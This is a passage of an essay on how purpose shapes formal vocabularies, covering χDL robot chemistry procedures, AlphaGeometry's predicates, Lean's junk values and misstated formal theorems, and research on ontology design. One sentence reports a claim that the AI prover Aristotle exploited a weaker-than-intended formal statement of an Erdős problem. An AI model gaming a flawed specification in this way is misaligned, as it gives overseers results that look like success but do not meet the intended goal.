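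2  <Add vessel="reactor" reagent="toluene"/>
3  <HeatChill vessel="reactor" temp="110 °C" time="2 h"/>
4  <Separate purpose="extract" product_phase="bottom"
       solvent="hydrochloric acid" from_vessel="reactor"
       separation_vessel="separator" to_vessel="filter"/>
5  <Add vessel="filter" reagent="sodium hydroxide solution"/>
6  <Filter vessel="filter"/>
7  <Dry vessel="filter"/>
```

Lines 1 and 2 add diethylamine and toluene to the reactor. χDL calls both reagents, although diethylamine will react with the intermediate and toluene is only a solvent, so here the word means little more than "something to add". Line 3 heats the mixture to about the boiling point of toluene, and lidocaine forms.

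In line 4, the robot shakes the mixture with acid. Lidocaine is a base, so it picks up a hydrogen ion from the acid and moves into the watery layer, which sinks below the toluene. The robot finds the boundary between the layers by measuring conductivity and sends the lower layer to the filter. Line 4 is the first line that mentions a product. In line 5, sodium hydroxide neutralizes the acid, and the lidocaine becomes a solid because it barely dissolves in water without the acid.

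Line 6 separates the solid from the liquid. The chemist wants the solid, so the liquid can be discarded. The Chemputer also sent the liquid from a filtration to a waste container in the first half of the synthesis. Someone who wanted a dissolved substance could filter in the same way and keep the liquid. Line 7 removes the remaining moisture.

The table splits the meaning of some common terms into a physical part and assumptions about the chemist. "Impurity" and "purify" come from chemists' general vocabulary, and the others appear in χDL's step descriptions or in the Glasgow group's accounts of the robot.

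| Term | What happens physically | What the chemist wants |
|---|---|---|
| Add | a substance goes into a vessel | the term doesn't depend on this |
| Stir | the contents of a vessel move | the term doesn't depend on this |
| HeatChill | the contents reach a temperature | the term doesn't depend on this |
| WashSolid | a liquid runs over a solid | the solid, without what dissolves |
| CleanVessel | a liquid rinses a vessel | the vessel, without what was in it |
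| product | a substance is present | that substance |
| impurity | a substance is present | the product without it |
| waste | material goes into a particular container | none of that material |
| purify | substances leave a mixture | one substance without the others |

"Product" and "impurity" name roles. The lidocaine synthesis starts from 2,6-dimethylaniline, which is a reagent at that point. Any of it left at the end is an impurity, though its molecules haven't changed.

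### Extraction and wash

The University of York's teaching page *extraction and washing* distinguishes extraction, which takes the desired material out of a mixture, from washing, which takes undesired material out. Chemists do both by shaking two liquids that don't mix and letting them settle into layers.

Suppose the toluene contains lidocaine and some unreacted intermediate, and adding acid moves the lidocaine into the acid layer but leaves the intermediate in the toluene. One chemist wants the lidocaine and another wants the intermediate. Both add the same acid, shake the funnel and separate the two layers. If they repeated the operation, their steps would still match, because both would add fresh acid to the toluene each time. They differ only in which layer they keep. The first keeps the acid layer and has extracted the lidocaine, while the second keeps the toluene and has washed the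 intermediate.

χDL records this difference explicitly. In the documentation that Yoshikawa and colleagues reproduce, the step Separate has a field called "purpose", whose value is "wash" or "extract". According to its description, "'wash' means that product phase will not be the added solvent phase", while "extract" means that it will be. A second field, "product_phase", takes the value "top" or "bottom". The first chemist would write "extract" and "bottom", and the second "wash" and "top".

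When the chemist adds a solvent, the two fields overlap:

$$
\text{purpose} = \text{extract} \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \text{product phase} = \text{phase of the added solvent}
$$

A program can derive either field from the other if it has data on which liquid is denser. SynthReader, the Glasgow group's program for translating published procedures into χDL, already uses a table of physical properties to identify the phases. "Purpose" is therefore mainly a convenience for chemists, who think in terms of washing and extracting.

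A designer could replace both fields with a destination for each layer, for example "upper layer to flask A, lower layer to flask B". The compiler has to work out these destinations anyway, since pumps can only move liquid from one place to another. A laboratory-data schema from NFDI, Germany's national research data initiative, has a field called "phase_to_keep", which avoids the word "product" but still marks one layer as wanted. York's teachers advise students to label and keep every layer until they have recovered the product. A robot that did this would not need to know which layer was wanted, at least until the next step, which would have to start from one of them.

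Chromatography, which separates a mixture by passing it through a column, is harder to rewrite in this way because the exact time when the product will come out is not known in advance. A chemist usually tests the separated portions to find the product. Rohrbach and colleagues instead programmed the robot to keep the portion that gives the largest detector peak. This replaces "product" with a physical description, and they say that it works for "a given well-performing reaction". If a reaction mostly failed, the largest peak could come from leftover starting material, and the robot would keep that instead.

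### Tests on robots

Mehr and colleagues made 12 compounds from published procedures on the Chemputer. They report a yield of 53% for lidocaine, as a share of the amount that the starting materials could in theory produce, and 52% for Dess-Martin periodinane, a reagent that chemists often make fresh at some risk of explosion. AlkylFluor, which chemists use to add fluorine to molecules, gave 23% overall. Its synthesis took five steps and some material was lost at each, so this corresponds to an average yield of about 75% per step.

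By 2022 the group had translated 103 reactions and run 53 of them. Yields were generally comparable to published ones, though chemists often had to adjust the procedure first. To test reliability, Rohrbach and colleagues ran one reaction 12 times. It succeeded 10 times, with an average yield of 94%, and failed twice because the robot misidentified the boundary between two layers.

Some evidence also suggests that the language doesn't depend on a particular robot. Mehr and colleagues used it to make a metal-oxide compound on a second robot with a completely different instruction set, though that robot could run only some procedures because it had no equipment for heating or filtering.

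The chemists' goal affected the code as well as the choice of terms. Rohrbach and colleagues wanted a process that delivered the target molecule rather than an exact translation of each published text, and they revised a file until the purity and yield satisfied them. The steps don't include that standard, so a robot could perform every step correctly and produce nothing useful.

### Language models as translators

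SynthReader translated procedures using 16,582 patterns for the phrases that chemists write, and could miss whatever didn't fit a pattern. Yoshikawa and colleagues replaced it with GPT-3.5 and a program that returned formatting errors to the model for correction. Their system produced a plan for 105 of 108 published procedures, compared with 92 for SynthReader. Chemists preferred the new system's plan in 75 cases and SynthReader's in 13.

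Many of the remaining mistakes came from conventions that chemists take for granted. "Wash with EtOAc (2 × 10 mL)" means two washes, but the model often wrote one. When a procedure included drying a solution over magnesium sulfate, the model wrongly used χDL's Dry step.

The survey *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) describes this division of labour as a general approach in which a language model translates prose into a formal language and a compiler prepares the result for the hardware. *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation* (Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin, 2026) presents the Glasgow group's latest version. One GPT-4o agent writes χDL, another compares it with the original text, and a simulation then checks that the robot could carry it out. Of 150 procedures, 149 (99.3%) became valid χDL, and 142 (94.7%) also passed the comparison and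 the simulation.

These figures measure whether procedures passed the checks, and a procedure can pass them all and still be wrong. In a separate set of 75 procedures, the share that passed fell from 93.3% to 85.3% when Pagel and colleagues removed the system's stored examples and chemical data. One that passed specified too high a temperature for boiling a methanol solution.

Pagel and colleagues also ran six of the translated syntheses, four on a Chemputer and two on a commercial robot that supports fewer χDL steps. In one source, written in German, the chemist lifts the flask halfway out of a hot oil bath. χDL has no step for lifting a flask, so the system lowered the temperature from 65 °C to 50 °C, which served the same purpose. Another source called for 30 extractions, and the system changed this to 3 because 30 looked like a mistake. That synthesis produced nothing, but a chemist who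 tried to follow the published text closely also got nothing, so the change probably didn't cause the failure.

Both changes required knowledge that isn't in χDL. The system had to infer why a chemist would lift the flask to replace lifting with cooling, and what a chemist was likely to have meant to correct 30 to 3. The robot receives only a temperature and a number of extractions, but the translator needs something like a human model to choose them.

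In the same work, the agents flagged 350 steps that the current χDL could not represent, and Pagel and colleagues grouped these into 26 suggested features, such as control over how fast a mixture heats. χDL also had no way to express adjusting a solution to a given pH, so the system estimated how much liquid to add. The flagged steps amount to a large set of competency questions drawn from published practice.

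In Chen, Chen and colleagues' *Vibe synthesis* (2026), chemists can state a target and any preferences instead of writing out the steps, and language-model agents choose the operations and send commands to the equipment. When one mixture formed an emulsion, an agent added salt and acid to separate the layers. Active human input made up less than 7.5% of the recorded actions and outcomes in the longer syntheses, including a ten-step synthesis of catharanthine, a precursor of anticancer drugs. This flexibility requires the agents to know more about what people want. In one task the user asked for a cheap iron catalyst, and in another a program ranked possible routes partly by safety. A χDL procedure can include the results of such choices without mentioning price or danger.

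### What the steps leave out

χDL's steps cannot express why anyone wants the compound. They have no terms for pain relief, sale or curiosity, and lidocaine's procedure would be the same whichever of these was the reason. Even the immediate goal can be misleading. After making Dess-Martin periodinane, Mehr and colleagues used it to turn menthol into menthone, and they joined all the steps into one program. Someone reading that program would naturally conclude that they wanted menthone. In fact they made it only to test whether the periodinane worked.

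A large collection of procedures would reveal more than a single one. Rohrbach and colleagues' database keeps earlier versions of a procedure alongside the final one, with their yields and failures. A system with access to it could learn which results chemists accept and which they try to improve. The amounts of each reagent might also be informative, since chemists tend to use an excess of the one they least mind losing.

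The choice of targets is another clue about the designers. The group selected reactions partly by how often other papers cited them, and its products include lidocaine and atropine, a treatment for nerve-agent poisoning. A system that could predict which proteins a molecule binds to might detect that several of the compounds act on the nerves of animals, and infer that whoever ordered them probably had a nervous system.

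All of these inferences would still be possible without the "purpose" field. Even the layer the chemist wanted would still be clear, because the next step starts from the vessel that contains it.

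## AlphaGeometry and Lean, task languages for mathematics

Most of χDL's steps describe something a chemist does for a reason. A statement that two lengths are equal doesn't describe an action, and its truth doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so a task language for mathematics can probably come closest to having no human terms. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program for olympiad geometry, uses a language with a short, fixed list of terms. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, lets users define new terms.

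### An olympiad problem in nine predicates

AlphaGeometry has two parts. A language model suggests points to add to a diagram, and a symbolic engine applies fixed rules to deduce whatever it can. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) list the nine predicates of the original 2024 version. The predicates cover equal lengths (`cong`), perpendicular lines (`perp`), parallel lines (`para`), three points on a line (`coll`), four points on a circle (`cyclic`), equal angles (`eqangle`), equal ratios (`eqratio`), and angles or ratios with a given value (`aconst`, `rconst`).

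*The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) treats points, lines and circles as the kinds of object in AlphaGeometry's language. But all nine predicates apply only to points and numbers, and a line appears only as a pair of points on it. By Quine's criterion, a problem written in these predicates seems committed only to points and numbers. The clearest trace of human convention is that angles run from 0 up to 180, because people measure them in degrees. This is a small case of Gruber's encoding bias.

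The first problem of the 2000 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) concerns two circles that cross at M and N. A line touches the first circle at A and the second at B, and M is closer to this line than N is. The line through M parallel to AB meets the first circle again at C and the second again at D. Lines AC and BD meet at E, while CD meets AN at P and BN at Q. Contestants had to prove that EP = EQ. If S and T are the centres of the circles, the nine predicates can express the problem like this:

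| Part of the problem | Predicates |
|---|---|
| AB touches the circles at A and B | `perp s a a b`; `perp t b a b` |
| M and N are on both circles | `cong s a s m`; `cong s a s n`; `cong t b t m`; `cong t b t n` |
| C is on the first circle, D on the second | `cong s a s c`; `cong t b t d` |
| CD passes through M, parallel to AB | `coll c m d`; `para c d a b` |
| AC and BD meet at E | `coll e a c`; `coll e b d` |
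| CD meets AN at P and BN at Q | `coll p a n`; `coll p c d`; `coll q b n`; `coll q c d` |
| Prove that EP = EQ | `? cong e p e q` |

The list leaves out that M is closer to AB than N, since none of the nine predicates compares distances. This is harmless because the theorem is still true if M and N are swapped. Leaving out the word "again" is worse. M is on both the first circle and the line CD, so the predicates allow C to be M, and then EP and EQ are usually different. The list therefore has an unintended model, much as the axioms for blocks did. A diagram rules it out by showing C and M as separate points. AlphaGeometry2, the second version of the program, has explicit predicates for recording such checks, including one for two points being distinct.

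### How the olympiad shaped the vocabulary

The nine predicates could express 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. For AlphaGeometry2, Chervonyi and colleagues examined what the remaining problems needed and raised this to 88%. Two new predicates express problems that require finding the size of an angle or a ratio. Three more express linear equations between angles or distances, which a 2024 IMO problem required. A placeholder symbol lets the language describe moving objects, for problems such as showing that a point always stays on some fixed circle. The new version also accepts points that must meet three or more conditions at once, whereas the old one defined each point as the intersection of at most two lines or circles.

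The remaining 12% involve three-dimensional geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations, or an arbitrary number of points. Chervonyi and colleagues divided the 45 problems from those years into 50 tasks, of which AlphaGeometry2 solved 42, slightly more than an average gold medallist. It tried and failed to solve two of the other eight, and could not attempt the remaining six because the language could not express them.

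The 88% is a share of the problems set by one competition. Surveyors would probably have wanted inequalities and a third dimension before moving points, but their predicates wouldn't have mentioned people either. The olympiad problems served as competency questions, and the designers' purpose shows only in their choice of terms.

*Newclid* (2024), which describes a rewritten version of AlphaGeometry, gives a similar reason for adding predicates for numerical measures, namely that questions about a specific angle or distance are "extremely common" in Euclidean geometry. Newclid's developers found traces of such predicates in AlphaGeometry's published code and supposed that somebody had planned to include them and then given up.

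The same purpose affects synthetic training data. AlphaGeometry2's language model learned from about 300 million theorems, which a program generated by drawing random diagrams and deducing facts about them. Chervonyi and colleagues deliberately avoided starting from human-written problems, but they extended the generator to produce theorems about moving points and balanced the types of question.

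### Why Lean divides by zero

Lean has no fixed list of mathematical terms. Its users have built Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems, and can add to it when a problem needs something new. A small program called the kernel checks every proof.

Mathlib's definitions are about numbers, sets and spaces, but their authors choose them partly for convenience. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give the example of limits. Textbooks usually define a limit using two small quantities, ε and δ, with variants for one-sided limits and limits at infinity. Mathlib uses filters, a more abstract notion that covers all these cases together. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, write that one of the pleasures of working in Lean is being able to adjust concepts to make them "better suited to our purposes".

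The best-known of these choices is that dividing by zero gives zero. Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib's authors need some value for 1/0. Users call this a junk value. In the same way, 2 − 3 is 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and so is the integral of a function that has no integral. Mathlib defines division by

$$
\frac{a}{b} = a \cdot b^{-1}, \qquad 0^{-1} = 0 .
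$$

Lean's convention that 1/0 = 0 does not make it possible to prove that 1 = 0. An attempted proof might multiply both sides of 1/0 = 0 by 0, which leaves 0 on the right, and then simplify the left side to 1. That simplification relies on the theorem that (a/b) · b = a, which requires b ≠ 0 in Mathlib as in a textbook, so Lean rejects the step. The ordinary rules don't cover the inverse of zero, so giving it a value contradicts none of them. *The continuous functional calculus in Lean* (2025) reports that most proof assistants set the inverse of zero to zero.

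The people who benefit are those who write proofs. The rule

$$
\frac{a+b}{c} = \frac{a}{c} + \frac{b}{c}
$$

needs no condition on c, because both sides are 0 when c is 0. Earlier versions of Lean required a proof that the denominator was not zero. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) explains that this caused trouble when users tried to replace one expression with an equal one, since the attached proof was about the old expression. Even 1/(2/3 + 4/5) contains three divisions and would need three such proofs.

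Some people in the Lean community disagree. Voss (2023), in *Opaque junk values for partial functions*, suggested hiding the junk values so that nobody could prove odd equations with them. In the discussion that followed, Reid Barton argued that Mathlib's approach was wrong, because people nearly always need to know that an expression makes sense, and if they had to supply the proof, later steps could reuse it. Others replied that well-chosen junk values save them from checking many tedious conditions. Gruber would probably have called 1/0 = 0 an example of encoding bias, since the value comes from how Lean handles functions and not from what mathematicians believe about division.

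### Statements that miss their meaning

The convention can mislead readers. Boldt (2025), in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, notes that a mathematician who sees a/b = 0 will conclude that a is 0, but in Lean b may be 0 instead, because Lean defines a/0 as 0. Experienced users answered that such junk values cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof. Because of these values, though, a statement with a valid proof may not mean what it seems to.

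The Riemann hypothesis shows how close this can come to mattering. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, and Mathlib's version is, in ordinary notation,

$$
\zeta(s) = 0 \;\land\; s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \;\land\; s \neq 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} .
$$

In textbooks ζ(1) is undefined, so many people would leave out the condition s ≠ 1. Lean gives ζ(1) a junk value of ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. If that value were 0, a version without the condition would be false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

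*Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) describes a case in which a junk value did change a statement. The intended lemma was that if a subspace U has finite dimension and V has a larger dimension, then V contains a non-zero vector perpendicular to everything in U. The first formal version used Mathlib's function for dimension as a natural number, which returns 0 for infinite-dimensional spaces. An infinite-dimensional V was therefore assigned dimension 0, which can't be larger than U's, so the formal lemma didn't cover that case. It was true and provable, but weaker than its authors meant it to be. They repaired it by comparing dimensions as cardinals, which can be infinite.

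Junk values are only one source of such errors. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them open problems. No polynomial satisfied the collection's original definition of a polynomial whose coefficients are all odd, because Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of the variable, and those beyond its degree are all 0, which is even.

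Estimates of how often this happens vary widely between collections. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 problems for testing AI provers. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, whose contributors review every submission, found 14 that were unfaithful to their sources, and it may have missed others. Seven had only small changes of meaning, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

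Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections and got 4,833 warnings, including 1,518 about possible division by zero. For 398 findings, the computer could prove that something was wrong. These figures aren't error rates, because the versions overlap and half of the 398 came from one collection that stated its problems as axioms, which a prover could cite without proving them.

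*Formal Conjectures* also classifies the 291 errors its maintainers have fixed. About 35% came from misunderstanding how Lean represents things, such as the coefficients of a polynomial. Another 48% were ordinary mistranslations, such as a missing condition. Removing junk values from Mathlib would therefore not have prevented most of the errors.

The kernel cannot settle disputes about meaning. An AI system called Aristotle proved a Lean version of problem 124 from a public list of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Two accounts accept the proof but disagree about what it proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that Aristotle exploited a formulation weaker than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* says that the statement contained an unintended extra condition, but that the proof did not rely on it.

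AI provers now help find these mistakes, since an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof often means that the statement is misstated. Interpreting a counterexample is harder than finding one. A prover with only Lean's rules could find that 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but nothing in those rules would indicate that Fermat meant to exclude it. The prompt in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) lists Lean's junk values and instructs the model to judge whether a statement is true in standard mathematics and fails only because of one of them.

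### General models and a formal checker

In 2026 the strongest results in mathematics came from general models trained on human text, and Lean was used to check the results. On 20 November the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion. The proof was released as a short note and 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper explaining the argument.

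*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof was correct. Several independent programs had checked it, including `con-leche`, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. People still had to read the statement, though not the 17 million lines. Experts had already vetted the statement as part of Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement.

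Existing problem statements helped in other cases too. According to *Formal Conjectures*, its collection already included the Jacobian conjecture and the Hopf problem when people announced solutions in 2026, and formal proofs confirmed both results. OpenAI used the collection's statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, for its own formal proof.

Checking a formal statement is harder when Mathlib lacks the vocabulary for it. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena had not heard of anyone who had carefully checked the library's definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement is right. Lean can express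 far more than AlphaGeometry's language because users can extend it, but somebody has to check that the new terms mean what people think they mean.

*Formal Conjectures* roughly compares general models with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean. The test has 100 statements. Half are research problems that have already been solved, and the rest are easier.

| System | One attempt without tools | With Lean |
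|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 68% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 27% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28% | 59% |
| AlphaProof | not applicable | 49% |

AlphaProof beat every general model that worked without tools, but lost to these three once they could use Lean. A hybrid, in which the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro planned proofs and passed some steps to AlphaProof, reached 66%.

This is good evidence that general models with a formal checker are now the better way to prove theorems, but weaker evidence about what a system confined to a formal language could do. The AlphaProof in this test is small, with 3 billion parameters, and ran without the extra training on each problem that it can use. AlphaGeometry2 was also ahead of general models in early 2025, when it solved 42 of the 50 olympiad tasks and the two general models that Chervonyi and colleagues listed beside it, OpenAI's o1 and a version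 of Gemini, solved none.

The most direct evidence comes from the same paper, in which Chervonyi and colleagues trained some of AlphaGeometry2's language models from scratch in the geometry language and others in natural language, and got similar results. In plane geometry, then, a model seems to lose little by training without natural language. But the model only has to suggest points. The symbolic engine does the deduction, and it solved 16 of the 50 tasks without a language model. Research mathematics has no comparable engine, and a prover may have to invent concepts that nobody has defined.

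The task includes none of the human text that Claude learned from. Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in terms of complex numbers and the zeta function, and a prover that had never seen a sentence about people could take exactly the same statement as input. Nobody seems to have trained such a prover at anything like Claude's scale, so it isn't known whether one could have found the proof.

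## How far the task determines the ontology: arguments and experiments

Mathlib's rule for dividing by zero and SNOMED CT's reading of diseases as clinical situations show that a purpose can influence an ontology, but not how much of the ontology would have been the same if it had been built for a different purpose, because nobody built that version. Researchers in artificial intelligence began arguing in the 1980s about how far purpose determines an ontology, and a few people have since tested parts of the question by experiment.

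### The interaction problem and Guarino's reply

Bylander and Chandrasekaran (1987), in *Generic Tasks for Knowledge-Based Reasoning*, held that the way people represent knowledge for solving a problem depends strongly on the problem and on how a program will reason about it. Others call this the interaction problem. It is a reason to doubt that builders of expert systems, programs that reason from a specialist's stored knowledge, could write that knowledge down once and use it for many problems, as they wanted to.

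Measles, for example, causes a fever and then a rash. A program that diagnoses patients might store this as "if a rash follows a fever, suspect measles", while a program that predicts the course of an illness might store "if the patient has measles, expect a rash within days". Neither program could easily use the other's rule. Bylander and Chandrasekaran expected such differences because the task largely determines which kinds of knowledge a program needs, and because builders have to encode that knowledge so that the program's inference method can use it efficiently.

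Gertjan van Heijst, Guus Schreiber and Bob Wielinga accepted the hypothesis when they designed a library of reusable ontologies. They proposed labeling each concept in the library by how specific it was to a domain and to a problem-solving method. In *Understanding, building and using ontologies*, Guarino (1997) replied that they had conceded too much to the hypothesis.

Guarino's reply distinguishes the symbol level, which concerns how knowledge is written down, from the knowledge level, which concerns what the knowledge is. He grants that the interaction problem exists at the symbol level. At the knowledge level, he says, it amounts only to the almost trivial claim that the knowledge needed to solve a problem depends on the problem. Knowledge can be relevant to a task without being specific to it. On this view, the two measles programs store the same fact in two forms, and an ontology should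 state that fact.

One of Guarino's examples is the concept of cost in CASNET, a medical diagnosis program. CASNET ranks hypotheses by comparing the weight of evidence for each with the cost of the observations needed to check it. Van Heijst and his colleagues labelled "cost" as specific to CASNET's ranking procedure. Guarino objects that observations have costs whatever program uses them. He would put a general concept of cost in a domain ontology and describe the ranking method in a second ontology. "CASNET-cost" would then specialize concepts from both ontologies, and changing the method would leave the domain ontology unchanged.

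In another example, a program that records patients' symptoms stores erythema, a reddening of the skin, as "head-and-neck-erythema = 2". Guarino would store an erythema with a location (head and neck) and a degree (2). The first form is enough for that program, but no other program could apply general knowledge about locations to it, because the location is only part of a name.

*Roles are not classes* (Van Heijst, Schreiber and Wielinga, 1997) is a reply to Guarino, partly about whether the interaction problem exists at the knowledge level. Its title suggests a good objection to his scheme, in which the disorders a program considers are a subclass of "hypothesis". Being a hypothesis is a role. If lesions were a subclass of hypotheses, every lesion would be a hypothesis, even one that no doctor or program has considered.

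Both sides accept that the task determines which knowledge is selected and that the method of inference affects its form. Guarino says that ontological commitments always more or less reflect particular points of view. The two sides disagree about what to presume about a concept introduced while building one application. Van Heijst and his colleagues would classify it as specific to that application, whereas Guarino would try at once to generalize it. He expects that the more people pursue reuse, the closer they will get to the "intrinsic, task-independent aspects" of a piece of reality, at least as people perceive it through common sense.

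That last step seems doubtful, because a concept that serves ten tasks may reflect a purpose the ten share. The groups that reused Gruber and Olsen's ontology of quantities, for instance, were all modelling physical or engineering systems. Guarino's "trivial" point also matters more than he allows, because if the task determines which knowledge is relevant, it also determines which terms an ontology leaves out.

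A later paper, *The Ontology of Tasks and Methods*, makes much the same division that Guarino wanted. It favours a standard vocabulary for domain knowledge and puts terms such as "hypothesis" and "plausibility" in a separate ontology of methods, which it describes as largely specific to goals and methods. This division doesn't establish how much of the domain vocabulary could be kept if the task changed.

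### Giving many modellers the same description

If a domain determined its own classes, competent people describing it for the same purpose should produce much the same classes. Graeme Simsion, an Australian consultant with some twenty years in data modelling, tested this for a doctorate at the University of Melbourne. A data model is a plan for a database that lists entities (the kinds of thing to record, such as customers), their attributes (such as addresses) and the relationships between them.

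In *Data Modeling News from the Ivory Tower*, Simsion (2007) summarizes 59 earlier empirical studies with 3,210 participants, of whom only 147 had a year or more of practical experience. Researchers derived most of the modelling problems from a "gold standard" answer they had prepared, and so assumed that there was one right answer. Professionals didn't agree on that assumption. Of 17 prominent practitioners whom Simsion interviewed, six leaned towards the view that modelling describes reality, seven leaned towards the view that it is design, and four took neither side or said that it depended on the modelling language.

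He recruited people for his own studies at twelve classes and seminars in Britain, Scandinavia, the United States and Australia. Of these, 459 handed in questionnaires or models, and 93% of those who reported their experience had more than a year.

In the first modelling experiment, participants watched an unedited video in which two people from a business explained what they needed. The transcripts filled less than a page. Simsion compared the resulting models on seven measures, including the number of entities, their names, how general they were, and whether a given concept appeared as an entity or an attribute. The 93 models used 291 different entity names between them. He and an assistant judged about two thirds of the models workable. He then gave ten of them to 19 independent experts, who disagreed about which was best, with four models each getting at least three votes.

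The count of names is the weakest of these results. Simsion merged obvious synonyms such as plurals and abbreviations, but two modellers could still have used different words for the same entity. He acknowledges that some of the variety may also have come from ambiguity in the video.

The second experiment removed most of that ambiguity. Its 83 participants were asked to produce a final design from a single entity with 22 attributes. They could split the attributes among several tables or replace specific ones with something more general. For example, a modeller who has "home phone" and "work phone" can keep both or create a table of phone numbers, each with a type. Almost all the models were workable. Simsion examined 39 in detail and found that all of them differed in structure, so programs written to do the same job with them would have differed "beyond simple naming differences".

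This is the clearest evidence that modellers differed in more than their choice of words, but Guarino could object that the 39 designs were logical models. He counts a conceptual model of a database as an ontology, but places a logical model, which specifies the tables, at the symbol level. The first experiment is closer to what he means by an ontology, but the differences found there are harder to separate from differences in naming.

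A third experiment tested for personal style. Each modeller worked on two of three problems, and those who chose general entities in one tended to choose them in the other. This preference didn't extend to attributes, so modellers don't seem to have a single taste for generality. Still, some differences between models come from the modellers' habits rather than the task.

Simsion, Shanks and Milton (2012) conclude in *Data modeling* that modelling in practice is better characterized as design than as description. The experiments support this for business databases. They provide less evidence about anatomy or chemistry, where builders can draw on classifications that scientists already agree on. They also don't show that the task determines the ontology. Participants in each experiment had the same task but produced different models, so the task left a great deal undetermined.

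An upper ontology might reduce this freedom, since it sets the general categories that builders use. Keet (2011), in *The Use of Foundational Ontologies in Ontology Development*, tested the effect on novices, who heard a lecture on DOLCE, BFO and the relation between parts and wholes, and then built their own ontologies. A third chose to start from an upper ontology. On average, this group added more new classes and axioms than those who started from nothing, and significantly fewer relations, perhaps because an upper ontology already supplies common ones such as "part of".

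The novices chose their own starting point, so the more able or more interested may have chosen the upper ontology, which could explain some of the difference. The measures also count only how much people added, and two ontologies with 40 classes each could divide a domain in entirely different ways. *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying* (2018) cites Keet's experiment as some evidence that upper ontologies make modelling more consistent, but notes that much of the case for them is assertion.

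### One disease, three purposes

Keet's *Bias in ontologies* (2021) came closer to addressing purpose. The survey lists eight sources of bias: philosophical assumptions, purpose, disagreements in science, level of detail, language, social customs, politics or religion, and economics. Keet illustrates purpose with three ways to represent the fact that hospitals treat COVID-19 patients with ventilation.

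- An ontology meant to be detailed and reusable would make ventilation a kind of treatment, and state that hospital patients take part in treatments.
- A database designer who wants fast processing would give each patient a field, "is on ventilator", with the value true or false.
- Someone indexing scientific papers would want a list of phrases, such as "ventilation therapy" and "mechanical ventilation", under one preferred label.

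The first two versions differ in what they can express. If the ontology includes treatments, a hospital can record that a patient had two periods of ventilation and that the second one failed. It can't record this in a field with only two values. The versions also differ by Quine's criterion, since the facts in the first kind of database require treatments to exist, while those in the second require only patients and truth values. Guarino would presumably call the second version a matter of encoding, like "head-and-neck-erythema = 2", but an encoding that drops distinctions changes the content, so the line between his two levels is less sharp than his reply requires.

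Keet also compared three real COVID-19 ontologies that separate groups released at about the same time in 2020. Each classifies the status of a case or a test differently.

| Ontology | Intended use | Status of a case or test |
|---|---|---|
| CIDO | integrating research on the virus, its hosts and drugs | negative, positive, presumptive positive |
| CODO | recording patients and the course of their illness | negative, positive, pending |
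| COVoc | finding and sorting scientific papers | possible, probable, or confirmed with one of five degrees of severity |

The intended uses could explain some of this. A clinic has to record tests that have no result yet, and papers often report on patients grouped by severity. But the three groups of developers also differed in other ways. CODO's developers worked in India and took its category for mild and very mild cases from the Indian government. The only infected family member CODO can represent is a spouse. Keet attributes this to an assumption that families consist of parents and their children, though she allows that the developers may have run out of time.

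Some of the faults Keet found have little to do with purpose. CIDO makes experimental drugs in clinical trials a subclass of COVID-19 drugs, so a search for COVID-19 drugs would return hydroxychloroquine, which no country had approved for the disease. That would be a mistake whatever purpose the designers had. Keet was also the only assessor, and a few of her judgments are debatable. For example, she finds a bias of purpose in CODO and COVoc but none in CIDO, although CIDO also has a purpose, which is to integrate research data.

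### Values in the choice between adequate classifications

A domain may allow several correct classifications. In *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal* (2015), the philosopher David Ludwig argues that choosing among them involves values. He imagines a zoo with Bengal and Sumatran tigers and asks how many species of tiger it has. Under the biological species concept, populations belong to one species if they can produce fertile offspring of both sexes. These tigers can, so the zoo has one species. The phylogenetic species concept counts the smallest groups that biologists can tell apart and that share a pattern of descent, so under that concept the zoo has two.

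Facts still limit the choice. The biological species concept separates mosquitoes that look alike but do not interbreed, which helped to explain the distribution of malaria in Europe, but it is of little use for organisms that reproduce asexually. Biologists choose a concept according to what they want to explain, which Ludwig argues depends partly on what people care about, such as malaria.

Sometimes the influence is more direct. The Alabama sturgeon is a critically endangered fish found only in part of one river. Recognizing it as a separate species would have put it on the US list of endangered species, and an industrial group along the river fought that protection. The dispute lasted until a lawsuit in 2000 required protection.

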